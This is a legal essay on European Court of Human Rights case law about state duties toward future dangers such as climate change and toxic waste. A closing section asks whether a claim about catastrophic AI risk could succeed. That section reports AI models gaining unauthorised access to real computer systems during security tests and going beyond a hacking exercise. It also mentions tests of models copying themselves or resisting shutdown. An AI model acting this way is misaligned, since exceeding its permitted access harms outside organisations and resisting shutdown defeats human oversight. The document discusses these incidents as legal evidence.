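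The majority's one good reason for its position, which Krenc acknowledged, was that individuals in Campania could obtain protection themselves, and on generous terms. But the outcome supports his practical argument. After the Court applied its rules on residence and time limits, only seven applicants remained in a case about a danger to millions of people. Several bereaved relatives lost because they applied a few months too late. An association representing current residents would have depended less on such personal details.

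### Müllner v. Austria

Mr Müllner, who has multiple sclerosis, has the best chance of any applicant so far of passing the individual climate test. He also has Uhthoff's syndrome, which makes his symptoms worse as the temperature rises. According to Verfassungsblog, he cannot move independently when it is hotter than 25 degrees Celsius and has to use an electric wheelchair. He lodged his application in March 2021, but the Court did not notify the Austrian government of it until June 2024, two months after *KlimaSeniorinnen*. He made his last submission in March 2025. The case had priority, but the Court had not decided it by 18 June 2026.

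Verfassungsblog's commentary argues that he clearly meets both conditions. He has a strong case on the first, because the effect on him is severe and doctors can observe it at a known temperature. The second is less certain, because Austria could argue that air conditioning and a wheelchair are reasonable means of adaptation, and Volkoff Peschon lost although she spent hot days shut indoors. But the wheelchair only compensates for his loss of movement, and if he can avoid that loss only by staying in a cooled room, the heat still severely restricts his private life.

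Even if the Court accepts Müllner as a victim, he may lose on the merits. Austria argues that it has followed EU climate law. Under the *Bosphorus* doctrine, the Court presumes that a state has respected the Convention when it carries out obligations from an organisation such as the EU, provided that the organisation protects fundamental rights to an equivalent standard. Applicants can rebut this presumption. Müllner replies that EU law sets only minimum targets, so Austria is free to do more, and that those targets are not meant to protect individual rights.

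A judgment in his favour would show how ill someone must be to qualify. It might reveal much less about anticipatory claims, since the heat already disables him every summer and he fears that this harm will get worse. A healthy person facing a future threat would still have to show some other kind of exceptional exposure.

### When a danger threatens everyone

An obvious objection to the test for individuals is that it makes a danger harder to challenge the more people it threatens. Suppose a leaking chemical plant and increasing heat each give the people exposed to it the same 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the next ten years. The 500 people who live beside the plant can probably all complain, but the five million who face the heat cannot, unless they can show that they are much worse off than the others.

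The Grand Chamber's reasoning makes this objection hard to dismiss. The Court sometimes accepts a complaint from people who belong to a class at risk from a general measure. It refused to do so for climate change because the class "could cover virtually anybody", so the approach would no longer limit who could complain. That is a reason to limit the number of cases, but it does not show that any particular person needs protection less. The Court acknowledged that if it defined victims too narrowly, people might be unable to bring a case before it even when a government had obviously failed.

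Síofra O'Leary, who presided over the Grand Chamber in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, has since defended its solution in *Courts and Climate Change* (O'Leary 2026). She accepts that the Court was wary of opening the floodgates and calls the combination of the two standing rules perhaps the "thorniest issue" in the case. She argues that the ban on an actio popularis rules out complaints about a general cause, but not collective action by or for people whom the problem actually affects. Human rights law usually looks back at a violation and asks who was responsible, whereas the effects of climate change lie mainly in the future and touch everyone to different degrees. Letting associations sue gives those people a way to bring their complaints without letting everyone bring a separate case.

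This is a good answer to the charge that nobody can challenge a general danger. The Swiss association won, and one well-prepared case is probably more useful to a court than thousands of applications making the same point. It also explains why the two rules belong together. Krenc likewise writes that the Court relaxed its approach to associations *because* it had tightened the conditions for individuals, and that otherwise there might have been an "extremely harmful gap" in protection.

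But the answer works only where an association can bring the case. O'Leary reports that Sweden's Supreme Court used the individual test from *KlimaSeniorinnen* to reject a class action by 600 young people, who had cited long-term risks without showing concrete effects on themselves. Because they sued as individuals, the rule for associations did not help them. It is also unclear how far that rule helps with right-to-life claims, since the European Court has never decided how an association could bring a complaint within Article 2.

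The Court's limit in *Cannavacciuolo* is a more serious problem for other widespread dangers. Refusing to hear the associations in that case did little harm to people still living in the listed towns, because they could apply themselves. But if the Court applied the strict individual test to another danger that threatens everyone, and reserved the associations' rule for climate change, there might be nobody who could complain until the harm had happened.

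## What must a state do under Article 8, and what is lost by not using Article 2?

An applicant who shows that Article 8 covers a future danger must still show that the state did too little about it. The fullest account of the state's duties is in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (paras 538–554), where the European Court of Human Rights gathered the duties from its earlier cases about factories, mines and waste and adapted them to climate change.

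### Duties that apply to any serious hazard

The state's first duty is to put a framework of rules in place. The rules must suit the risk and compel everyone involved, including private companies, to take practical steps to protect the people whose lives the activity might endanger. Authorities that fail to carry out a measure required by national law do not automatically breach the Convention, because they may have protected people in some other way.

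How much a state must do depends on where the danger comes from and how far anyone can reduce it. An inspector can order a factory to replace a corroded tank, so a state will usually have less excuse for failing to protect people from an explosion there than from a landslide after an earthquake.

Other duties concern how the authorities reach their decisions. Before a complex decision about the environment and the economy, they must carry out suitable investigations and studies to predict and evaluate harmful effects, but they do not need complete data on every point. The public must be able to see the conclusions. The state can design the decision-making procedure as it likes, but the people affected must be able to take part and have their arguments examined. If a threat is imminent, the authorities must immediately release any information that would help people protect themselves.

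These procedural duties are useful to someone who fears a future accident, because a court can check whether a government studied a danger without deciding how great the danger is. But a government with enough studies on file can win even if the studies have gaps, as happened in the case brought by residents of Milford Haven.

People must also be able to take some of these complaints to a national court. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court found a separate breach of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, because the Swiss courts had dismissed the association's case without seriously examining it. The Swiss courts had reasoned that there was still time to stop global warming from reaching the critical limit, but the Court found that they had not examined the scientific evidence well enough to say so. It also said that if future harm is real and highly probable unless the state acts, the fact that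 it is not strictly imminent should not by itself keep people out of court. This is one of the Court's most helpful statements about future harm, but it applies narrowly, because Article 6 covered the association's complaint that Switzerland was not carrying out its existing climate law and did not cover its demand for a better one.

### Less latitude on aims than on means

States normally have a wide margin of appreciation in environmental cases. For climate change, the Court gave them a reduced margin in deciding whether to combat it and what targets to set, and a wide margin in choosing how to meet those targets (para 543). A government can therefore choose freely between a carbon tax and a ban on oil heating, but it has much less freedom to postpone carbon neutrality until 2090.

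The Court reduced the margin on aims because the threat is grave and may become irreversible, there is a general consensus about what is at stake, and the states have themselves committed to becoming carbon neutral. It also mentioned the states' "generally inadequate track record" over several decades. For the same reasons, it said climate protection should carry considerable weight against any competing considerations.

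The Court derived a fairly specific duty from this. Each state must reduce its emissions substantially and progressively, with a view to reaching net neutrality within about three decades, and must put intermediate targets into binding national rules. The Court said that the global temperature goals in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, are not enough by themselves to determine whether a particular state has complied with the Convention, because each state has to work out its own path to neutrality.

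Judge Tim Eicke, who partly dissented, thought the majority had invented this duty without any basis in Article 8. The general duty to regulate dangerous activities was already well established, so his objection is strongest against the details, such as the three decades. Those details depend heavily on treaties and on an international body of scientists. A state facing an equally grave danger that no treaty covers could argue that, without the same consensus and commitments, it should have the usual wide margin in choosing its aims as well as its means.

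### How Switzerland failed the five-part test

To decide whether a state has stayed within its margin, the Court asks whether the legislature, government and courts have had due regard to five needs (para 550). The table lists them alongside what the Court noted about Switzerland. All percentages are cuts from 1990 levels.

| What the authorities need to do | What the Court noted about Switzerland |
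|---|---|
| Set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions that remain until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method | A 2022 law aimed for net zero by 2050 but was not yet in force. Nobody had tried to quantify the remaining budget |
| Set intermediate targets that could, in principle, achieve the overall goal | No law set targets for 2025–2030 |
| Provide evidence that they are meeting the targets | The target for 2020 was a 20% cut. The average cut over 2013–2020 was about 11% |
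| Keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence | In 2009, the government's own assessment had found that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 |
| Act in good time, appropriately and consistently | After voters rejected a new law in 2021, parliament filled the gap only until 2024 |

The Court makes an overall assessment, so a state that fails on one point has not necessarily breached Article 8. The Court concluded that Switzerland had "critical lacunae", or gaps, in its rules, had missed its earlier targets and had not acted in good time. It did not rule on each point separately.

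The Court gave heavy weight to Switzerland's lack of a carbon budget. Switzerland argued that there was no established method for calculating one country's share of the world's remaining emissions, and that its existing policy had a similar effect to a budget. The Court doubted that any climate framework could be effective without quantifying the emissions it allowed. It agreed with Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which had rejected the argument that a national budget was impossible to calculate.

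The association estimated that, if the emissions remaining from 2020 were shared equally among everyone in the world, Switzerland could emit another 440 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, consistent with a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. On its planned path, Switzerland would reach that limit by about 2034. The Court mentioned this estimate but did not adopt it, and it declined to settle the parties' disagreement about other studies that criticised Swiss policy. Switzerland lost because it had not calculated how much it could still emit, and the Court did not say what the right figure would have been.

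This makes the test easier for judges to apply, because they can see that a country has no target for 2025–2030 without knowing much about climate science. But it may also let a state satisfy much of the test with a well-drafted law and a plausible carbon budget, even if critics think the budget far too generous. The requirement to provide evidence of progress limits this somewhat, because a state cannot rely on targets that it keeps missing.

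The Swiss government also pointed out that voters had rejected the new law in a referendum, and said they had objected to the proposed measures, not to the goal of cutting emissions. The Court answered that the law had a gap after 2020 however the country organised its legislative process, so a state cannot excuse a breach of the Convention by showing that its voters chose it.

A state must also protect people from the effects of climate change that it can no longer prevent, for example during heatwaves. The Court did not examine whether Switzerland had done this, because the failure to control emissions was enough to breach Article 8.

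### Assessing an activity before allowing it

*KlimaSeniorinnen* is about a country's whole climate policy, while *Greenpeace Nordic*, the case about oil exploration licences in the Barents Sea, is about what a state must do before it permits one potentially dangerous activity. The European Court of Human Rights held that the state must first assess the activity's environmental impact (para 318). The assessment must be timely, thorough and honest, and use the best available science. The Court derived this duty from its earlier cases, the precautionary principle, the grave and irreversible nature of the risks, and the rulings of other international courts. The International Court of Justice, for example, had advised earlier in 2025 that states must assess the climate effects of certain proposed industrial activities.

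For oil and gas, the assessment must at least estimate the greenhouse gases the project would produce, including those from burning the fuel abroad. The authorities must also consider whether the project is compatible with their duties under national and international law to act against climate change. And they must consult an informed public while "all options are still open" and pollution can still realistically be prevented at its source (para 319).

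Norway had not done all of this before it awarded the licences in 2016. Under Norwegian law, the authorities must carry out a broad assessment and a public consultation before they open an area of sea for exploration. They can then license companies to explore without another assessment. A company that finds oil must submit a plan for development and operation, normally with its own impact assessment, and the government must approve the plan before production begins. When Norway opened the south-east Barents Sea in 2013, it put off assessing the climate effects. The Court agreed with the applicants that the process leading to the 2016 decision was "not fully comprehensive".

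Norway won because it could still remedy its incomplete assessment at the production stage. An exploration licence does not entitle a company to expect approval for production. The Norwegian Supreme Court said in 2020 that the constitution obliges the authorities to refuse a production plan if climate and environmental concerns at that time require it. The EFTA Court, which interprets European Economic Area law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, had ruled that national courts must remedy the failure to carry out a full assessment. The Norwegian government also assured the European Court of Human Rights that it would assess the emissions from burning the oil whenever it considered a new production plan.

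The Court placed a lot of trust in these guarantees. It acknowledged that the ministry had apparently approved several earlier projects without assessing their combustion emissions or climate effects. It also warned that Norway could "completely undermine" the purpose of assessments by often waiving them, as the law allows in individual cases. But it saw no structural problem, and it expected people to be able to use a later assessment to challenge a project before production started.

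Some options may no longer be open by then. According to Norway's own planning paper, it generally takes ten to fifteen years to start production in a new area. A company may therefore have worked for a decade and spent a great deal of money before anyone calculates the emissions, and a government will find it harder to refuse approval than it would have been at the start. The Court's answer is that the government remains legally free to refuse. The duty is therefore less demanding than it first sounds, because in a process with several stages, a state can postpone the full assessment as long as it completes it before authorising the step that causes the harm.

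### No right to a particular measure

In *Fliegenschnee*, the Austrian case about banning the sale of fossil fuels, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 does not entitle anyone to a particular measure, by a particular authority, under a law of the applicant's choice (para 33). This follows from the wide margin states have in choosing means. The conclusion was especially easy to reach in this case because the applicants had asked a minister to impose the ban, and the Austrian courts had held that the minister had no power to do so.

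The next paragraph of the decision may cause applicants more difficulty. Global 2000, the environmental organisation, had cited a report by Austria's Environment Agency. The agency projected that, in the sectors covered by an EU regulation, existing measures would cut emissions by only 27% between 2005 and 2030, while the regulation requires 48%. The Court accepted that Austria was on course to miss its target. But it said that citing this finding alone was not enough for the overall assessment it had to make, because the organisation had not explained what was wrong with Austria's rules as a whole. It also gave particular weight to the fact that Global 2000 had apparently tried no remedy other than its request to the minister.

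This is rather strict, since the agency belongs to the Austrian government and the gap was large. Still, the Swiss association had presented a much fuller case. Its lawyers had set out the gaps in the legislation, calculated a carbon budget, and told the Court that it should not specify which measures Switzerland had to take. An applicant who wants a state to deal with a future danger seems to do better by showing that the state's whole system of protection is inadequate than by asking for the one measure that would help most.

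### The same duties under Article 2

The Grand Chamber used Article 8 alone in *KlimaSeniorinnen* partly because the principles under the two articles are similar "to a very large extent" (para 537). In *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, Corina Heri (2025) agrees that the duties overlap but argues that the rights are not interchangeable. She points out that Article 8 has a limitation clause (the second paragraph, which lists the purposes that can justify an interference) and tends to give states a wide margin of appreciation, while a violation of Article 2 is particularly grave.

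The European Court of Human Rights decided *Cannavacciuolo*, the case about toxic waste in Campania, under Article 2 alone, but all the duties it set out would fit easily into a judgment under Article 8. Italy had to assess the pollution comprehensively, manage any risk it found, investigate the effects on people's health, combat the illegal dumping and burning, and give residents timely information about the risks (para 395). As Heri notes, some of the standards in the judgment, including those on due diligence and on proving causation, came from Article 8 cases.

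Italy also had a wide margin in choosing its means (para 396), as it would have had under Article 8. Switzerland arguably had less latitude, at least over its aims, under Article 8 than Italy had under Article 2, although Italy did not dispute that it should stop people from dumping toxic waste.

The two judgments differ more in how closely the Court examined the authorities' actions. In *Cannavacciuolo*, it examined the Italian measures one by one. Italy adopted its first general measure for mapping the pollution in December 2013, although the authorities had known about the dumping since the early 1990s. That measure covered only farmland and irrigation water, and testing of some plots had still not begun in 2021. Rules for assessing contaminated farmland had been due since 2006, but Italy adopted them only in 2019. When the Court asked about the registers of waste sites that municipalities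 were supposed to keep, the government named only seven municipalities that had set one up. Italy cited seven sets of criminal proceedings, but the Court found these too few, and some too poorly documented, to show that the state had protected the residents.

The Court concluded that Italy had not shown that it "did all that could have been required of it" to protect the applicants' lives. This test is more demanding than asking whether a state stayed within its margin of appreciation, because it starts from what people needed and requires the government to prove that it acted. In *Hardy and Maile*, under Article 8, the Court had looked only for a manifest error.

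Heri contrasts the strong assessment in the Italian case with the "deference and minimalism" of *KlimaSeniorinnen*. This fairly describes how much the Court examined in each case, but it is less clear that the choice of article caused the difference. The Italian authorities had received twenty years of warnings from their own parliament, and the government's evidence had many gaps. Few governments with such a record would have withstood close scrutiny under either article. The Court was also quite demanding towards Switzerland once it had found gaps in the legislation, and it did not accept the new Climate Act's promise to propose concrete measures "in good time".

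### What Article 2 would add

The limitation clause could matter more, but *Cannavacciuolo* cannot show how much, because the dumping was illegal and Italy had no legitimate economic benefit to set against people's lives. A lawful and useful activity would be a better test. Suppose a chemical works employs 2,000 people and has a one in 500 chance each year of a fatal explosion. A safety upgrade would reduce that to one in 5,000, but the owner would rather close the works than pay for it. Under Article 8, the government can openly argue that the town's livelihood justifies leaving the works as it is. Under Article 2, it would have to argue that requiring the upgrade would impose a disproportionate burden on the authorities, or that its other safety measures are good enough. It might still win, because the Court does not expect states to remove every risk, but it could not so easily present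 the residents' safety as one interest among several.

This advantage of Article 2 has been small in climate cases. The Court said that climate protection should carry considerable weight, which leaves less room for economic arguments. When it ruled for Norway, it did not rely on the value of the country's oil. If the Court has not given a danger such weight, an applicant who has to rely on Article 8 could be at a greater disadvantage.

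A finding that a government failed to protect people's lives may also embarrass it more than a finding about private and family life, even if both concern the same gas terminal, though this difference is harder to measure. A state can suspend Article 8 to some extent in a public emergency, but it cannot suspend Article 2 in peacetime. This might matter to people who want to prevent a disaster if a government wanted to relax its safety rules during a crisis. Article 2 can also oblige the state to investigate after someone has died, and sometimes to prosecute those responsible, but the duty to investigate is of little use for preventing a disaster.

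Another loss falls mainly on future applicants. Each time the Court sets Article 2 aside, it leaves open how probable and how close a disaster must be before the right to life applies. Governments can therefore keep arguing that a danger is too remote, and applicants have few precedents to cite in reply.

### Italy's two-year order

The clearest practical difference between the Swiss and Italian judgments is what the Court ordered. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Italian case, it used the pilot-judgment procedure, which allows it to identify a structural problem behind many complaints and tell the state how to solve it. According to Heri, the Court had never used this procedure in an environmental case before.

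Italy has to draw up a comprehensive strategy that brings together its existing and planned measures, with timetables and an indication of the resources needed. The strategy must make clear which authority is responsible for what, because national, regional and local bodies had not coordinated their work well enough. The Court also told Italy to set up an independent body to monitor progress, with members from outside the state, such as representatives of civil society. It also called for a single public website or similar platform where residents can find out about the pollution and what the authorities are doing about it. Italy has two years from 30 April 2025, when the judgment became final.

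The Swiss judgment contains no such list. The Court said the issues were too complex for it to be "detailed or prescriptive" (para 657). It let Switzerland choose its measures, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body of government representatives that checks whether states carry out the Court's judgments. The association had not asked for damages, and it received 80,000 euros for its legal costs.

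The Italian order does not seem to have depended on the right to life. The pilot procedure is not confined to Article 2, and the Court said it used it because the problem had persisted, Italy's response had failings, and many people were affected and urgently needed a remedy. Thirty-six similar applications, with about 4,700 applicants, were already waiting. A future case under Article 8 could meet the same conditions. It may also be easier to tell a state how to organise the clean-up of one region than how to run its climate policy, which affects transport, heating, farming and industry.

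A pilot judgment can make applicants wait longer. The Court postponed for two years all similar applications it had not yet sent to the Italian government. It also put off deciding compensation for the successful applicants, and said its approach may depend on how the Committee of Ministers assesses Italy's response. That gives Italy a reason to comply, but sick and elderly applicants may die before they see the result.

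### What has happened in Switzerland

The Committee of Ministers reviewed Switzerland's response in March and September 2025, and that year it also invited the country to consider setting up an independent climate council. On 30 September 2026, the Swiss government, the Federal Council, told the Committee that it would not do so. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance that began with the Court's judgment in April 2024. *Klima-Urteil* (Anliker, 2026) reports that the association and Greenpeace responded by calling for a tougher approach to Switzerland.

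The Committee examined the case for a third time in December 2026 and kept it open. *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (Anliker, 2026), a press release from the applicants' side, says that Switzerland must now explain how it can meet its 2030 target and how it will monitor its climate policy without a council. *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that the Committee sees "certain risks" that Switzerland will not fully meet its targets under current plans. According to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026), the next review will take place by December 2027, more than three and a half years after the judgment.

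The applicants said in a press release that the Committee had clearly found that Switzerland is not complying. The refusal to create a council is weaker evidence of non-compliance than it may seem, because none of the five parts of the Court's test requires an independent body and the Committee had only invited Switzerland to consider one. Switzerland can plausibly argue that its wide margin on means lets it choose how to monitor its policy. Its position on the 2030 target is weaker, because the test does require a state to provide evidence that it is meeting its targets or is on the way to doing so.

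Some of the difficulty comes from the judgment itself. The Court assessed the law as it stood on 14 February 2024, when the Swiss parliament was already working on new legislation. In his separate opinion, Judge Eicke warned that by the time the Court rules on a set of laws, the state has often replaced them. He also doubted that either the Court or the Committee could properly check a country's climate policy. Switzerland's 2022 report to the United Nations on its climate measures ran to 297 pages, and a team of 21 experts had reviewed its previous submissions. The Committee consists of representatives of the member governments, many of which have missed their own climate targets. It cannot fine a state or change its laws, but it can ask the Court, by a two-thirds majority, to rule whether a state has failed to comply.

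The Committee is asking Switzerland simpler questions than whether every detail of a carbon budget is sound, such as how it intends to meet a target it has set for itself. Judge Eicke may have been right that such a body cannot judge those details. The Committee's supervision has obliged the government to answer in public and has regularly let the applicants point out what is missing. It has not yet persuaded Switzerland to accept the one new institution that the Committee suggested.

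### Italy's deadline and an earlier case

Italy has not yet missed the Court's deadline, which is 30 April 2027. Its government has less room than Switzerland's to call a measure optional. If Italy refused to set up an independent monitoring body, it would be rejecting something the Court itself had specified, and the Committee's decision would be much easier. The applicants also benefit because outsiders can check whether the strategy, the monitoring body and the information platform exist. It will take longer to find out whether they lead to cleaner soil and water.

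An earlier case from the same region suggests that the work may go on long after the deadline. In *Di Sarno and Others v. Italy* (2012), the Court found that Italy had failed to ensure that waste in Campania was properly collected and disposed of. *Cannavacciuolo* records that in 2019 the Committee of Ministers noted encouraging progress in separating household waste, but also that by February 2018 Italy had removed only a minimal part of the waste that had piled up before 2009. In September 2022, more than ten years after the judgment, the Committee was satisfied with the progress in removing the old waste but reported no significant progress in collecting sorted waste.

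Financial penalties did not produce a quick solution either. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Italy to pay a daily fine over waste management in Campania. The fine had cost Italy about 130 million euros by 2018, according to Heri. Italy was still paying it in September 2019. In January 2021, an Italian official responsible for tackling the fires reported that the region still lacked waste facilities, and that this was one reason people kept burning rubbish illegally.

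## Would a claim about catastrophic AI risk be examined under Article 8?

Nobody appears to have asked the European Court of Human Rights to rule on catastrophic AI risk. No such claim is known in a European national court either, although a minor case could have gone unnoticed in the courts of 46 countries. Any answer therefore has to come from how the Court has handled cases about gas terminals, toxic waste and heatwaves.

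The Court's own material on AI deals with problems other than catastrophic risk. The European Court of Human Rights' background paper for judges, *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers case law on freedom of expression, fair trial and discrimination, and has no section on Article 2. In Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025), Judge Arnfinn Bårdsen points out that none of the Court's key judgments on digital technology concerns AI as such. The rights he singles out include privacy, free expression and free elections, but not the right to life. He also expects AI cases to reach the Court only after states have applied their own rules, which would be a difficulty for an applicant who complains that the state has none.

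In December 2026 the charity ClientEarth and the organisation Leitmotiv complained to the UN Human Rights Council about OpenAI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council* that they object to the company's emissions strategy, so this is a climate complaint.

Three imaginary applications illustrate the difficulties. Anna, who is 35 and healthy, fears that a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models) will escape human control and kill everyone. She complains that her government is doing too little to prevent this. An association with 3,000 members complains that the same state has no adequate law on frontier AI. Four kidney patients depend on dialysis at a hospital, and the health ministry knows that an attacker using AI could easily shut down the hospital's computers. The national courts have rejected all three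 complaints.

### The evidence a court would see

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court had little scientific dispute to settle. According to the association's German-language summary, KlimaSeniorinnen (2024), the judgment rests on more than 100 pages of facts and law that Switzerland or the Council of Europe's member states had accepted. Much of the science came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Researchers had also estimated how many people heatwaves had already killed.

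The closest counterpart for AI is a new United Nations body of scientists, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first work, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also says that policymakers need evidence to act but may not get clear evidence until it is too late.

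*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, so an applicant could present it as the nearest thing to an agreed account of the risks. The government would reply that the panel gave only technical feedback, and that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The government could also cite the other half of the dilemma, which is that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

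Experts disagree about whether the disaster Anna fears is at all likely. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, reports that experts' views on the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios vary widely. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. A court deciding the case now could not simply adopt that judgement, because the systems have improved a great deal since then.

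Researchers are trying to make the question more concrete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests of whether models can copy themselves or resist shutdown, and of how often and why they do so. But it lists assessing this risk as a research priority, and there is not yet an agreed estimate. The Dutch judges in *Urgenda*, by contrast, could start from a range of emission cuts that states had already endorsed.

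Developers' own reports may help applicants more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During security tests, its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

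Both the applicant and the government could cite the figures from Anthropic's searches. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A government could argue that four incidents in 481 million is a negligible rate. But the search was deliberately broad and included many tests unrelated to hacking, so most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

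The rate was much higher in a test where the model did have the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A government would certainly point out that the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its generally released models.

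This evidence would show a judge that models sometimes act outside their instructions on real networks, and that their developers do not always notice at once. It does not show a threat to anyone's life. The argument that such behaviour could lead to mass death depends on several disputed steps.

The documents are much better evidence of what governments know. Under both articles, the Court asks whether the authorities knew or ought to have known about a danger. The institute that ran the British test also helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the United Kingdom could hardly claim to be unaware of the concern. The UN's human rights chief has also warned that AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, 2026). Such a warning puts governments on notice, but it does not show how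 large the risk is.

### An argument from the right to life

The fullest legal argument that states must already act against catastrophic AI risk relies on the right to life. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. They argue that it has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies. They conclude that a state cannot use the lack of scientific consensus as a reason to wait when many leading experts fear irreversible harm.

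They then bring the principle into human rights law. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies, and from threats that no human controls, such as the mudslides in *Budayeva*. So the duty would apply whether the danger came from a careless developer or from an AI system that had escaped its developer. Druzin and colleagues reject the idea that the duty arises only when there is a "real and immediate risk", the test from *Osman*, because human rights law would then be of little use against grave but uncertain dangers. They conclude that states must assess the risks of AI and regulate how companies develop and operate it.

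They are right that *Osman* fits badly, since the Court devised that test for cases with a known attacker and an identified victim. It also makes sense that a duty to prevent disasters must begin before they happen. They quote Yuval Shany, the lead author of the UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life, who compared ignoring the causes of a violation to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted.

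They write that the Court has recognised a duty to protect life from dangerous activities whose threat had yet to materialise, citing *Öneryıldız*, which concerned a waste site, and *Kolyadenko*, which concerned a reservoir. But in both cases the disaster had already happened. The judgments show that the duty exists before a disaster, because the states breached it by failing to prevent one, but not that anyone can go to court to enforce it at that stage.

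Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Tătar*, the Romanian gold-mine case, which the Court moved from Article 2 to Article 8. Their precautionary argument therefore supports a claim under Article 8 at least as well as one under Article 2, the article they chose. They also cite the Torres Strait decision because the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life ten to fifteen years away. However, the Committee rejected the right-to-life claim, partly because Australia still had those ten to fifteen years to act.

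Lawyers also disagree about the precautionary principle itself, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary international law, and at least one scholar confines it to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed the principle in its general comment, in a passage about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to have to prove their products are safe, but in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read the principle as reversing the burden of proof.

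The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and substantial while there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk at all. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good answer to someone who wants no regulation, but it does not establish how much regulation a court should require, a question they leave to others.

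It is also hard to say how small a risk must be before the duty no longer applies. Druzin and colleagues say that experts generally agree the risk from AI is not zero. That cannot be enough, because one could say the same of many physics experiments. An opinion they cite, from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, offers a more usable threshold: the duty of precaution applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Warnings from leading researchers, together with the incidents of 2026, arguably meet that standard, but the Strasbourg Court demands more of someone in Anna's position.

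### Anna's fear of extinction

The Court would probably reject Anna's claim without considering how dangerous AI is. She can complain of a future violation only if she has reasonable and convincing evidence that it is likely to affect her personally. If she is right about the danger, it will affect everyone else as much as it affects her. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court refused to treat such a broad class of people as victims.

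Anna would do no better under the special test for climate change, if the Court extended it to AI, because she cannot show unusually intense exposure. The Court usually considers how far the applicant lives from the danger, but living near a data centre would not make her more likely to die in an AI catastrophe.

*Hardy and Maile* is the best precedent Anna could cite under Article 8, because the Court accepted potential exposure without asking how likely an explosion was. But the Court had official documents about the applicants' own town. Anna can produce official reports about frontier AI, though none describes a particular danger to her home or town.

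She might rely on her fear instead. If a doctor diagnosed a severe anxiety disorder, she would have a present harm to her private life, which Article 8 can protect and Article 2 cannot. After *Greenpeace Nordic*, the Court would ask for a medical certificate and evidence that she suffers more than other people who follow the news about AI. It might also ask whether treatment would help. If she won on this ground, the state could perhaps comply by offering her better psychiatric care, without reducing the risk from AI.

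Suppose the Court nevertheless accepted Anna as a victim. Under *KlimaSeniorinnen*, Article 2 then applies if she faces a serious risk of a significant decline in her life expectancy. She can expect to live another 50 years, so a 10% chance of extinction within the next ten years would reduce her life expectancy by about four and a half years, which is surely significant. A 0.1% chance would reduce it by about 16 days. Experts disagree so widely that Anna could probably find a respectable witness for the 10% figure, and the government one for the 0.1% figure.

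Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey records only opinions about what could happen. In *Tătar*, the Court was not convinced even by a hospital's figures on respiratory disease, which counted people who had fallen ill.

### The association without an AI law

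The association's first problem is whether it can sue at all. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court confined its special rule for associations to climate change.

But the association has a better argument for an extension than the Italian ones had. Residents of the polluted towns could apply successfully in their own names, but Anna cannot, so turning the association away might leave nobody able to complain until it was too late. Some of the Court's other reasons for the rule also apply to AI. The evidence is complex, the litigation would be expensive, and today's children have much to lose but little influence over present decisions.

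The arguments against extending *KlimaSeniorinnen* to AI are at least as strong. In that case the Court drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental organisations access to the courts, and no similar treaty exists for organisations concerned about AI. Scientists also largely agreed about climate change. If the Court accepted a claim about AI, associations worried about engineered viruses and nuclear war would soon bring their own, and the Court would have to explain why these dangers resemble climate change more closely than toxic waste does. A Chamber of seven judges is unlikely to extend the ruling by itself. The Grand Chamber might do so if individual claims kept failing while the evidence of danger grew.

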